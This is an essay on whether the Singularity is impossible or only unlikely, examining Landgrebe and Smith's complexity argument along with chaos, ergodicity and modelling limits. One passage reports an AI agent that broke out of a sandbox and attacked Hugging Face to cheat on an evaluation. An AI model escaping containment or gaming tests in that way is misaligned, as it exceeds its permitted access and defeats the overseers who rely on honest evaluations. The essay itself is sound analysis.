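# Is the Singularity Impossible or Only Unlikely? Arguments from Complexity and the Limits of Modelling

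## What the Singularity is, and what "impossible" and "unlikely" mean here

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point after which the development of artificial intelligence (AI) becomes self-sustaining, irreversible and beyond human control. Most accounts of how it would happen rely on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, each faster than the last. A "takeoff" is the period in which AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it, whether that takes days or decades. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) means AI that can handle the range of problems humans can, at least as well as they do.

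Skeptics disagree about whether a Singularity is impossible or only unlikely. Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that it is mathematically impossible, because intelligence belongs to complex systems that no mathematical model can capture. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the idea rests on implausible assumptions about growth, which makes the event unlikely but not impossible. Comparing these positions requires knowing which event each one concerns and how strong each claim is.

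### Where the idea comes from

The modern idea goes back to the Oxford statistician Good (1965), who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this the "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

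The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the event its name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) focused on greater-than-human intelligence, which he thought could arrive through computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human brain. Once such intelligence drove progress, he expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" and a point past which present-day models of the future would be useless. Vinge made the loss of control part of the event, whereas Good had treated control as a condition that might or might not hold.

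By the time philosophers took up the subject, the word had several meanings, and Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separated three of them. In a loose sense it covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results. In what he calls the core sense it means Good's intelligence explosion. In a very strict sense it means that speed and intelligence go to infinity at a finite date. The strict sense comes from a simple sum. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that AI systems running on the newest computers do the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

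2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics forbids this, since a finite supply of energy would be enough to stop it. In this strict sense the Singularity is impossible, and nobody in the dispute needs to deny this. But a process can go a very long way before it reaches a physical limit, and Chalmers sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the limit.

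His own argument concerns the core sense and has three steps. The first is that AI at least as intelligent as an average human will exist within centuries. The second is that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow within decades. The third is that superintelligence, meaning AI at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse, will follow within further decades. Each step is qualified by "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of interest in continuing, or deliberate prevention.

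That qualification marks a disagreement with Vinge. He conceded that the Singularity might never come, perhaps because minds need something machines lack, or because single neurons compute far more than most people suppose. But he also wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because each advance in automation gives too great a competitive advantage for any ban to hold. If he were right, we would only need to ask whether the Singularity is possible. His inference seems too quick, because plenty of things that no law of nature forbids never happen, whether because they cost too much, something goes wrong, or people decide against them.

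### Four claims in one word

Predicting a Singularity in the full sense means predicting that AI will reach human level, that AI will improve AI, that the improvement will accelerate, and that people will lose control of it. Some of these could happen without the others, which is easy to miss when one word covers all four.

Human-level AI, as Chalmers defines it, matches an average person, and an average person cannot design AI systems, so reaching that level need not lead to a Singularity. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, whom Landgrebe and Smith cite from 2017, expected human-level AI within thirty or forty years but gave half a dozen reasons why no Singularity would follow, including diminishing returns. AI can also contribute to AI research well before it reaches human level. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sees in current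 systems the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly improving AI), though he adds that they still cannot keep learning as they work. Even with machines doing all the research, progress can hold steady or slow down rather than accelerate if each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

An intelligence explosion is also distinct from a loss of control. An explosion led by Good's docile machine would stay under control at least as long as the machine stayed docile, and control can fail without an explosion. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox (a closed testing environment), reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Asked about the case in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group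 said that the system had escaped while still working on a task people had given it, that it had set no goals of its own, and that OpenAI had been able to shut it down.

Days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, its chief executive Sam Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Journalists explained the term to their readers in different ways. Quiroz-Gutierrez described the singularity as AI that surpasses humans. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, described it as the point when the technology can improve itself, and The Week as the point when humans can no longer keep up with the speed of that improvement. Altman's own essay of June 2025, "The Gentle Singularity", describes a gradual transformation in which each new capability becomes routine, and Quiroz-Gutierrez takes him to mean a change that begins while people are still in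 control. Gary Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, complained that none of the executives who talk this way has defined the term.

The complaint is fair, and the usage has kept spreading. In the newsletter *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reports telling an audience at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting that the early stages of the singularity have begun. In November Elon Musk announced on X that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity. He was reacting to an Anthropic researcher's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, together with the company's AI (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). The computer scientist Yann LeCun replied that there is still no car that drives itself in all conditions. Musk and LeCun disagreed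 about how capable AI is, but neither addressed whether it improves itself at an accelerating rate or whether anyone can stop it.

Landgrebe and Smith define the Singularity as the point after which AI development becomes irreversible and uncontrollable. A gradual change with people in charge does not fit that definition, so Altman's remark is not evidence against their view. Their Singularity requires all four claims to be true, so the sceptic has the advantage of needing only one to fail. Landgrebe and Smith dispute the claim about human-level AI, and so they also need the premise that no Singularity could happen without it. Thorstad disputes the claim about acceleration.

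### Three senses of "impossible"

Four technical terms appear in nearly all of the impossibility arguments. A program is a finite list of exact instructions that a computer carries out one step at a time. A mathematical model is a set of equations or rules that represents some part of the world and is used to calculate how that part behaves. A neural network is a mathematical model with a great many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure changes gradually until the network's outputs fit a body of examples. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a huge quantity of text to predict what comes next, and systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on one. A neural network running on a computer is part of a program, so a limit on all programs would also apply to every AI of the present kind.

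Landgrebe and Smith distinguish technical, physical and mathematical impossibility. Something is technically impossible if nobody can do it with the technology available at the time, so a claim of technical impossibility can become false as technology improves. Their example is controlled nuclear fusion that yields more energy than it takes in. This example is already dated, because in December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers had delivered to it, though the lasers drew far more energy from the grid.

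Something is physically impossible if it would break a law of nature. One example is a perpetual motion machine, to which Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI. When they define the term, they use another example, that no object of any type can swim forward in a very viscous fluid, and they credit this to the physicist Edward Purcell's "scallop theorem". But Purcell's theorem only rules out swimming by a stroke that looks the same run forwards or backwards, like the opening and closing of a scallop's shell. Bacteria are so small that water is in effect that viscous for them, and they swim by turning a corkscrew-shaped tail. This mistake doesn't damage the book's main argument, but it shows how a theorem that rules out one way of doing something can later be misreported as ruling out every way.

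Mathematical impossibility matters most to Landgrebe and Smith. A problem is impossible in this sense if it has no solution, regardless of data, hardware or human cleverness. One of their examples is the halting problem, which has a short proof and so provides a convenient standard for other claims of mathematical impossibility.

Some programs eventually stop, while others run forever. A general checker would be a program that takes the text of any program, together with any input, and always reports correctly, in finite time, whether that program would stop on that input. No such checker can exist, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. The proof starts by supposing that one exists.

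1. Call the checker H. For any program P and any input, H outputs either "stops" or "runs for ever", and H is never wrong.
2. Use H to write a second program, D. Given the text of a program P, D first runs H to find out what P would do with its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If D stops, then H, which is always right, must have output "stops" for this case, and on that output D loops for ever. If D runs for ever, H must have output "runs for ever", and on that output D stops.

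Both cases lead to a contradiction. Anyone who had H could write D in a few lines, so H cannot exist.

The theorem holds regardless of a computer's speed or memory, so no future computer will get around it. But it only rules out a checker that is right about all programs. A checker can still give correct answers about a great many programs and return "don't know" for the rest, and such tools exist.

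Turing's halting proof relies only on definitions and logic. An argument that AGI is impossible must also rely on claims about the world, for example that the brain is a complex system of the relevant kind and that engineers can reach AGI only by modelling it. Evidence could overturn these claims, however good the mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith consider whether new mathematics might prove them wrong, and answer that this would take discoveries more far-reaching than the differential calculus, and that no proposal for such an advance is even on the horizon. This is a reason for confidence, but it is the kind of reason people give for technical impossibility, since it depends on a judgment about future discoveries and Turing's proof does not.

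### What "unlikely" commits a speaker to

Calling the Singularity unlikely means accepting that it could happen but giving it a low probability. The claim means little without a specified event and period. Good specified both in 1965, when he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In 2010, Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

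Evidence can count against a probability estimate without conclusively refuting it. The twentieth century ended without the machine that Good had thought "more probable than not". Anyone who makes such estimates must expect to be wrong fairly often, so one miss does not show that Good was unreasonable, though it does count against the reasoning behind his estimate. Someone who calls the Singularity unlikely also has to revise that estimate when relevant evidence comes in, and cannot use a low probability as a reason to ignore the question. Chalmers thinks that even a small chance of an event this large would be worth preparing for.

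Landgrebe and Smith remark that other sceptics, including Walsh, LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker, argue only that the Singularity might not happen, whereas they themselves argue that it never will. These conclusions are different, but the difference is much less sharp for a reader deciding what to believe, who may not be certain that the impossibility argument works.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from such doubt. They were thinking about safety reports, such as those on whether a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth. When a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, its authors have in fact given the chance of disaster on the assumption that their own argument is sound. Write X for the event and A for "the argument is sound". The probability a reader wants is then

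P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) stands for the probability of X if A is true. They mention the case in which a report declares X completely impossible. That makes P(X | A) zero, and the first term disappears. The second does not, unless the reader is certain of the argument or certain that X would not happen even if the argument failed.

Suppose a reader is 70% confident that some argument for the impossibility of the Singularity is sound, and thinks that if it is unsound the chance of a Singularity is 20%. Then

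P(X) = 0 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

or 6%. Both inputs are invented for illustration, and the answer depends heavily on them. With 95% confidence in the argument it drops to 1%. With 70% confidence and a 50% chance if the argument fails, it rises to 15%. The 20% also stops people from confusing a failed argument with a false conclusion. An argument may contain a mistake while the thing it was meant to exclude still never happens, so somebody who finds a hole in the case for impossibility has not thereby shown that a Singularity is coming. To fill in that second number one has to look at how AI research actually behaves, and a reader who finds the impossibility argument fairly convincing needs it too.

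A 70% chance of being right is not insultingly low for a careful argument with several parts. If an argument has five independent premises, each 93% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 70%. Ord and colleagues recommend asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it fits the case, and whether the calculations are right. One of their examples is Lord Kelvin, who used the planet's temperature and the conduction of heat to estimate that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, but left out heat from radioactive decay, which nobody then knew about. To estimate roughly how often published work goes wrong, they use retractions of biomedical papers. One statistical model suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and they treat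 this as a lower bound on serious error. An argument that draws on physics, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, with specialists in each disputing its premises, surely deserves more doubt than those rates imply.

The extra uncertainty could raise or lower a middling probability estimate, but it can only raise an estimate of zero. More worryingly, no argument is ever free of doubt, so formally nothing counts as impossible on this method, not even a solution to the halting problem. But thousands of people have checked Turing's half-page proof, and the remaining doubt is too small to affect any decision. On this view, the difference between his result and the case against AGI is how much doubt remains.

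A second, independent argument for the same conclusion also reduces the doubt. If each argument deserves 70% confidence, the chance that both fail is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and with the same 20% as before, the probability of a Singularity falls from 6% to 1.8%. This calculation requires the arguments to be independent. If both assume that building an intelligent machine requires a mathematical model of the brain, both fail if that assumption is wrong, so the second argument adds very little.

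## Complex systems, chaos and ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith divide systems into logic systems and complex systems. A logic system, in their sense, is one whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. They count every machine as a logic system, including every computer that runs an AI program, and the human brain as a complex system. Judging their case against AGI therefore requires understanding what makes a system complex, as well as two mathematical notions, chaos and ergodicity, which are easy to confuse but quite different.

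### Three meanings of "complex"

In everyday speech a complex thing is one with a lot of parts. Physicists who study complex systems call that merely complicated. Holovatch, Kenna and Thurner (2016), in *Complex systems*, give particle physics as an example of something complicated but not complex, because the particles always interact in the same way. In a complex system the interactions themselves change as the system runs. Two equations express the difference:

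dσᵢ/dt = F(σ, M)

dMᵢⱼ/dt = G(σ, M)

Here σᵢ is the state of part i, such as a person's wealth, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the interaction between parts i and j, such as how much two people trade. F and G are the rules of change. A complicated system needs only the first equation, because M stays the same. In an economy, trade changes people's wealth and wealth changes whom they trade with, so both equations apply at once. In general, nobody can find a formula for the state of such a system at any later time.

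Such a system can still be modelled mathematically. Holovatch and colleagues' own example from physics is general relativity, in which matter bends space and the bending affects how matter moves. Einstein's equations describe this interaction, and physicists have used computers to solve them for two colliding black holes, accurately enough to recognise the resulting gravitational waves in their detectors. Sometimes the model can also be simplified. A city's bus network changes over years and its passengers' journeys over hours, so a model of one day's traffic can treat the network as fixed.

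By this standard, a very large program can be complicated without being complex. Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, describe GPT-3, an early large language model, in this way. It has about 175 billion adjustable numbers, but once trained it is a fixed algorithm.

A problem can also be complex because solving it takes a lot of computing. A driver who wants the shortest round trip through 30 towns has about 4 × 10³⁰ routes to choose from. Clever methods avoid trying them all, but the work can still grow very fast as towns are added. The distances between the towns never change, however, so this is not a complex system in the physicists' sense.

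### The seven features

Landgrebe and Smith's book lists seven features of complex systems, and Simon (2023) sets them out one by one in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. In the examples below, the child, the playground and the animals come from Landgrebe and Smith's 2021 paper, and the cell comes from Simon.

1. The system changes its own make-up. New elements and new ways of behaving appear and old ones drop out. A child who learns to walk can move in ways for which no earlier description of the child had a variable.
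2. Interactions depend on the kind of element. In a cell, an enzyme called a kinase moves a phosphate group from the energy carrier ATP to a protein, and the three cannot swap roles. For two planets, by contrast, a few quantities such as mass and velocity settle everything.
3. Several of the four basic forces of physics act together. In the human body, gravity loads the bones, electromagnetism governs the chemistry, the strong force holds atomic nuclei together and the weak force makes a little of the body's potassium decay.
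4. The system is non-ergodic, which means roughly that one stretch of its history is a poor guide to the full range of what it might do. Patterns form among children in a playground and can dissolve at any moment for any number of reasons.
5. The system is driven: a supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium. Food does this for an animal and sunlight for the atmosphere.
6. The system depends on its context. Some animals behave in one way in one habitat and quite differently in another.
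7. The system is chaotic, so that small differences at the start grow into large ones later, as they do in the weather.

Landgrebe and Smith count a system as complex if it has at least one of these seven features, while Simon calls a system "fully complex" only if it has all seven.

Some of the features don't separate brains from machines well. All four forces act in a stone, and a battery drives a laptop. Landgrebe and Smith deal with such cases by considering only a machine's main function. They say a steam engine is a logic system if we consider its pistons, and a complex system if we consider the heat lost in its boiler. That seems reasonable, but it makes complexity depend partly on which aspect of a thing we want to model. Complexity also depends on the timescale. They use the solar system as an example of a logic system, which it is over the length of a space mission, but the planets'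 orbits are chaotic over tens of millions of years.

Simon thinks that computers can already run systems with these features. One of his examples is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Another is the training of a neural network, during which the network's adjustable numbers keep changing but may never leave one region of their possible values. He calls such systems only "arguably" fully complex, and the case depends on assessing features such as energy supply inside the simulated world rather than in the computer's hardware. He also notes that researchers disagree about how much chaos there is in a healthy brain.

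Landgrebe and Smith's main authority is *Introduction to the Theory of Complex Systems*, a textbook by Stefan Thurner, Rudolf Hanel and Peter Klimek. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that Thurner and his coauthors reject the view that complex systems "will never be understood" and write that "complex systems are algorithmic". Thurner (2018), in *Virtual social science*, explains that "algorithmic" means that states and interactions update each other step by step, much as a running program updates its memory. Researchers who cannot solve the equations can therefore often write F and G as update rules and run them.

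Landgrebe and Smith answer that the textbook applies "algorithmic" to natural processes, not computer programs, and that nobody can fully work out the laws of those processes. They are right that calling a process algorithmic doesn't give anyone the algorithm. But Thurner regards finding the rules as the field's task, and he is hopeful about it. His test case is Pardus, an online game with about 480,000 registered players, whose makers have a record of all the players' actions and interactions. He concludes that a quantitative and predictive science of such a society "might indeed be possible". A game is a much narrower world than a city, and no city keeps records like that. Still, Landgrebe and Smith cannot cite this literature as if it had settled the question in their favour.

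### Chaos

Chaos needs neither many parts nor changing rules. One line of arithmetic is enough:

x → 4x(1 − x)

The rule can be applied repeatedly, starting with a number between 0 and 1. From 0.3 it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994, then about 0.022. The rule involves no chance, so anyone who starts from exactly 0.3 gets the same sequence.

A substitution brings out the chaos. Write x as sin²θ, where θ is an angle. Then

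4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

Each step doubles the angle, so it also doubles any error in the angle. The error in x grows faster at some steps than at others, but on average it doubles too. Suppose the measured starting value has an error of 10⁻¹⁰. After n steps the error is about 2ⁿ × 10⁻¹⁰, which reaches 1 when n is about 33. Since x lies between 0 and 1, the forecast is by then worthless. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely delays this by only about 10 steps, because 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand.

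The same substitution gives a formula for the value after any number of steps, xₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ₀), where θ₀ is the starting angle. Mathematicians can therefore solve this system completely, but nobody can predict it for long from a measured start. Three bodies moving under each other's gravity have no general formula of this simple kind. Yet Simon (2024) notes in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* that NASA approximates such motions well enough to have steered a spacecraft into an asteroid 160 metres across and 7 million miles away. Lacking a formula is a different problem from lacking a usable forecast, and anyone who argues from complex systems has to specify which one they mean.

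Rounding also causes errors. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so after about fifty steps the computed value of x is unrelated to the true one, even if the starting value was exact. Holovatch and colleagues mention the same effect in meteorology, where one forecasting program can give very different results on different machines because the machines round differently. Carrying more digits solves the problem for the one-line map, but for the atmosphere it removes only the rounding error and leaves the error in measuring the starting state.

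Some things about a chaotic system remain easy to predict. Although an ordinary measurement of the starting value is too imprecise to predict x at step 1,000, we can predict how often x will fall in each region. From almost any starting value, x is below 0.1 for about 20% of steps and between 0.45 and 0.55 for about 6%. Exceptions include 0.75, which the rule leaves unchanged.

### Ergodicity

Those steady percentages are a case of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average along one long history equals the average over all possible histories. The formal definition, which Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, take from standard mathematics, starts with a set of possible states, a rule T that takes the system from each state to the next, and a probability measure μ that T leaves unchanged. The system is ergodic if every set of states that T maps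 neither into nor out of has probability 0 or 1. In other words, no wall divides the states into two regions that both matter and between which the system never passes. For such a system the mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that

lim (1/n) [f(x) + f(Tx) + f(T²x) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] = E[f]

as n grows without limit, for almost every starting state x. The left side is the average of some quantity f along a single history. The right side is its average over all states, weighted by their probability.

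The map x → 4x(1 − x) satisfies the definition, so it is both chaotic and ergodic. A system can also be non-ergodic without being chaotic. For example, somebody could pick at random between a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails, then toss the chosen coin forever. Averaged over all possible histories, half the tosses come up heads, but each history is all heads or all tails. The process is therefore non-ergodic, even though every toss after the first is perfectly predictable.

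Landgrebe and Smith's example of an ergodic system is a bottle of water at rest, in which each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere over time. They say that heating or shaking the bottle makes the motion non-ergodic. But disturbing the water does not necessarily do this, since steady stirring keeps water away from equilibrium and can still carry every molecule through every part of the bottle.

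They also discuss a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. A player stakes some money and a fair coin decides each round. On heads the player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5, and on tails by 0.6. The average factor per round is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so the average wealth over all possible players grows by 5% a round, and after 100 rounds it is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the stake. But a typical player gets about as many heads as tails. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and fifty such pairs leave 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 of the stake. The typical player has lost more than 99% of the money in a game that is, on average, hugely profitable.

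Both figures are correct, because a few enormous winners pull up the average. Only about 14% of players finish ahead after 100 rounds. More than half of the average comes from the roughly one player in 60,000 who throws at least 71 heads and ends with more than a million times the stake. Wealth is non-ergodic in this game because almost no player's history looks like the average over all histories. The coin tosses themselves are ergodic, so the term describes a particular quantity rather than the whole system.

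A program of a few lines can simulate this process. It sets wealth to 1, draws heads or tails at random, multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, and repeats. The histories it produces have exactly the right probabilities, although it cannot predict a real player's next toss. So a process can be non-ergodic and still be modelled mathematically.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and reply that the simple example "does not generalise to real complex systems", which lack the recurrent patterns that a model needs. They have a point, because the rules of a conversation or a market often change, unlike the fixed rules of the gamble. But then the changing rules make real systems hard to model, and the non-ergodicity adds little. Of the seven features, the first (changing make-up) and the sixth (dependence on context) look like much better grounds for their conclusion than the fourth (non-ergodicity).

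### Describing, explaining and predicting

What counts as modelling a system depends on the model's purpose. Landgrebe and Smith distinguish describing, explaining and predicting, and say that science becomes more useful in that order. Plain English is enough to describe how a parrot looks for food, but explaining the behaviour takes more than that, and predicting it takes a mathematical causal model.

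The order is less strict than this suggests. Harbour towns had usable tide tables centuries before Newton explained the tides, so people can predict what they cannot explain. Conversely, we can fully explain Peters's gamble but cannot predict the next toss.

Simon distinguishes a model meant to predict when and where a particular hurricane will reach land from one that generates storms with the general profile of hurricanes. The program for the gamble fully reproduces the gamble's general behaviour but cannot predict how a particular run will go. A deterministic model gives one answer for each input, while a stochastic model gives probabilities, which often reflect the uncertainty better when a system is chaotic and its starting state is uncertain.

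Rapaport also distinguishes simulation from emulation. In his usage, a simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation also reproduces how the original produces those outputs, perhaps down to the same algorithm. He asks why a machine would need to predict a conversation to take part in one, when a partial description or explanation of how people talk might be enough.

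Landgrebe and Smith require a model to be "synoptic and adequate". According to Simon (2024), a synoptic model is one that people could use to build a system or emulate its behaviour, and an adequate model meets the requirements set for it. An adequate model may be only approximate, as long as its errors do not affect the task. This standard is more lenient than the phrase "mathematically impossible" might suggest. It also means that anyone who calls a model inadequate must specify the task.

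### What weather forecasts can and cannot do

The weather is a standard example of a complex system, and people have modelled it every day for decades. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, call a forecast "a partial emulation of the actual weather". In their 2021 paper, they write that weather forecasts are never accurate over longer periods and that climate models are never accurate.

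To make a conventional weather forecast, meteorologists combine millions of observations into an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere. A computer then applies the equations of physics to move that state forward in small time steps. Because the estimate is never quite right and its errors grow, forecasting centres run the program dozens of times from slightly different starting states. If it rains in 70% of the runs, they can put the chance of rain at around 70%. Forecasters can be fairly confident when the runs stay close together, but not when they scatter.

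Since February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a machine-learned system alongside its physics-based one, and in July 2025 it added a version that makes many runs at once. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration put machine-learned global forecasts into operation in December 2025. The European system is a neural network trained on decades of reconstructed past weather, with no equations of motion written into it. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its recent state, then uses its own output to forecast further. By the Centre's own measurements it beats the physics-based forecasts on many counts, and it needs only a small fraction of the computing. So a useful model of part of a complex system can be learned from data without anyone writing down the system's laws.

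Chaos still limits machine-learning forecasts, however. The new systems start from much the same imperfect estimate of the atmosphere as the old ones, and neither can predict whether it will rain on a particular street on a particular afternoon two months from now. The atmosphere is also harder to predict than the one-line map in one respect. Small errors in the map all double at the same average rate, so extra precision always extends the forecast by extra steps. In the atmosphere, an error the size of a thundercloud grows much faster than one the size of a storm system, so each improvement in fine detail extends the forecast by less than the one before. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in the 1960s that this sets a limit to day-by-day forecasting, which meteorologists usually put at around two weeks. Useful forecasts have lengthened toward that limit by about one day per decade.

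Beyond that range, averages remain predictable. Next July in Berlin will almost certainly be warmer than next January, and we can predict this without knowing the weather on any given day. Climate models predict such averages under changing conditions, and their errors are errors in those averages. They aren't designed to predict the weather on a particular day in 2050, so their inability to do so isn't a flaw.

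By Landgrebe and Smith's definition, a five-day hurricane forecast with an error of a hundred miles or more is adequate for deciding which ports should start to prepare, but not for predicting which house will lose its roof. Simon observes that computer models, "imperfect though they are", are the best tools anyone has for coping with hurricanes.

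## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that complex systems cannot be modelled

Forecasters get by with models of the weather that are good enough for some purposes and useless for others. Landgrebe and Smith hold that no model of the human brain will ever be good enough for building a machine with general intelligence, and that the reasons are mathematical. In the foreword to *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith set out the argument in numbered steps, which run roughly as follows. ("Neurocognitive system" is their term for the brain and nervous system as the source of thought.)

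- A1. An AGI would have to be a technology at least comparable to human beings in intelligence.
- A2. The only way to engineer such a technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
- B1. To emulate a system's behaviour in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts that behaviour.
- B2. Nobody can build a model of this kind for a complex system.
- B3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
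- B4. Therefore nobody can emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
- C. Therefore AGI is impossible.

The argument is valid. Suppose somebody built an AGI. A1 and A2 imply that they emulated the human neurocognitive system, and B1 implies that they had a predictive model of it. But that system is complex according to B3, and B2 rules out such a model for any complex system. So anyone who thinks AGI is possible has to reject a premise. Landgrebe and Smith then add that a Singularity would require an AGI, and conclude that the Singularity is impossible too.

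A1 is true by definition, while A2 and B1 are open to serious dispute. But B2 deserves close scrutiny even from a reader who grants them both, because it contains all the argument's mathematics. If B2 means only that nobody knows how to build such a model, then C means only that nobody knows how to build an AGI.

B2 also depends on what "complex" means. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith describe complex systems as ones that cannot be modelled well enough for reliable technological use, so a complex system "almost by definition" has no predictive model. On that definition B2 is trivially true, and B3 becomes the claim that needs proof. If "complex" means having features such as a changing make-up or chaos, B3 is fairly easy to accept, but B2 is a bold claim about nature. The argument needs one meaning throughout. Landgrebe and Smith officially define complexity by the features, but they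 don't always keep to this. In 2024 they wrote that a nuclear reactor is a logic system until it gets out of control, when it becomes a complex one. But a reactor under control is already far from equilibrium, which is one of their marks of complexity, and an accident mainly makes it less predictable.

### How the argument differs from earlier scepticism

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that the AI of the day, which worked by applying logical rules to symbols, was bound to fail because most human thought does not follow such rules. Landgrebe and Smith agree with him, but point out that he relied on Martin Heidegger's philosophy, whereas they rely on the mathematics of complex systems. They also extend his conclusion to neural networks and any other type of AI software that anyone might invent.

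Landgrebe and Smith also discuss more recent sceptics. Erik Larson wrote in 2021 that nobody has any idea how to build an AGI, but left open whether somebody eventually will. The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that human-level AI cannot come from systems that learn from data without a model of causes, but he does not rule out AGI by other means. Landgrebe and Smith class nearly all such views as arguments that the Singularity "might not happen". They make an exception for the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence, though they find his supporting arguments limited.

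Landgrebe and Smith's own claim is stronger in two ways. They argue that engineers will never build a machine with even a crow's general cognitive performance, and they do so without appealing to a soul or anything else outside physics. As materialists, they hold that everything in the brain obeys physical law, but that our mathematics is inadequate to describe the result. According to the publisher, the core argument "remains the same" in the second edition (2025), and the reasons are still mathematical.

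### Turbulence and the many-body problem

To support B2, Landgrebe and Smith go through the available kinds of mathematical model and argue that each fails on complex systems. Turbulence, the irregular swirling of a fast-moving fluid, is one of their main test cases. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, they call it one of the very simplest sorts of complex system and say that no model lets anyone compute its flows. If mathematics cannot model even turbulence, it seems unlikely to be able to model the brain.

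Physicists have had the equations of fluid motion since the nineteenth century, so the difficulty lies in using them. It depends on a quantity called the Reynolds number:

Re = vL/ν

where v is the speed of the flow, L its width and ν the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. Flow at a low Reynolds number is smooth. In a pipe, turbulence usually sets in somewhere above 2,000.

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published a theory of turbulence in 1941. In his picture large eddies break up into smaller ones and pass their energy down, until the smallest eddies lose it to friction as heat. He could then work out how the energy is shared among eddies of different sizes:

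E(k) ∝ ε^(2/3) k^(−5/3)

where k is large for small eddies and ε is the rate at which energy passes down. Landgrebe and Smith write that Kolmogorov's work raised hopes of a mathematical understanding of turbulence, and that researchers later abandoned those hopes. This is only half the story. Measurements in wind and tidal currents fit the formula closely over a wide range of sizes, though the theory does worse on rare, violent bursts. Kolmogorov did not give anyone a way to predict where each eddy will go, but he did give a mathematical model of a complex system that predicts some of its behaviour well.

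The theory also predicts how much computing it takes to simulate a turbulent flow directly. The ratio of the largest eddies to the smallest grows as Re^(3/4), so a three-dimensional grid fine enough to capture them all needs about Re^(9/4) points. That is about a billion points at a Reynolds number of 10,000, and about 6 million billion at 10 million, which is typical of an aircraft wing. The number of time steps also grows, so the total computation increases roughly as Re³, or a thousandfold for each tenfold increase in the Reynolds number. The largest simulations so far use tens of trillions of points. Aircraft designers therefore mostly use models that approximate the effect of the small eddies and need less computing, and they still get useful figures for lift and drag.

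So people can simulate turbulent flows, though the computation required rises steeply. Because of chaos, even a very fine simulation can't track the individual eddies of a particular flow for long, but it can still get the flow's average behaviour right. Turbulence therefore supports B2 only if an adequate model has to track individual eddies.

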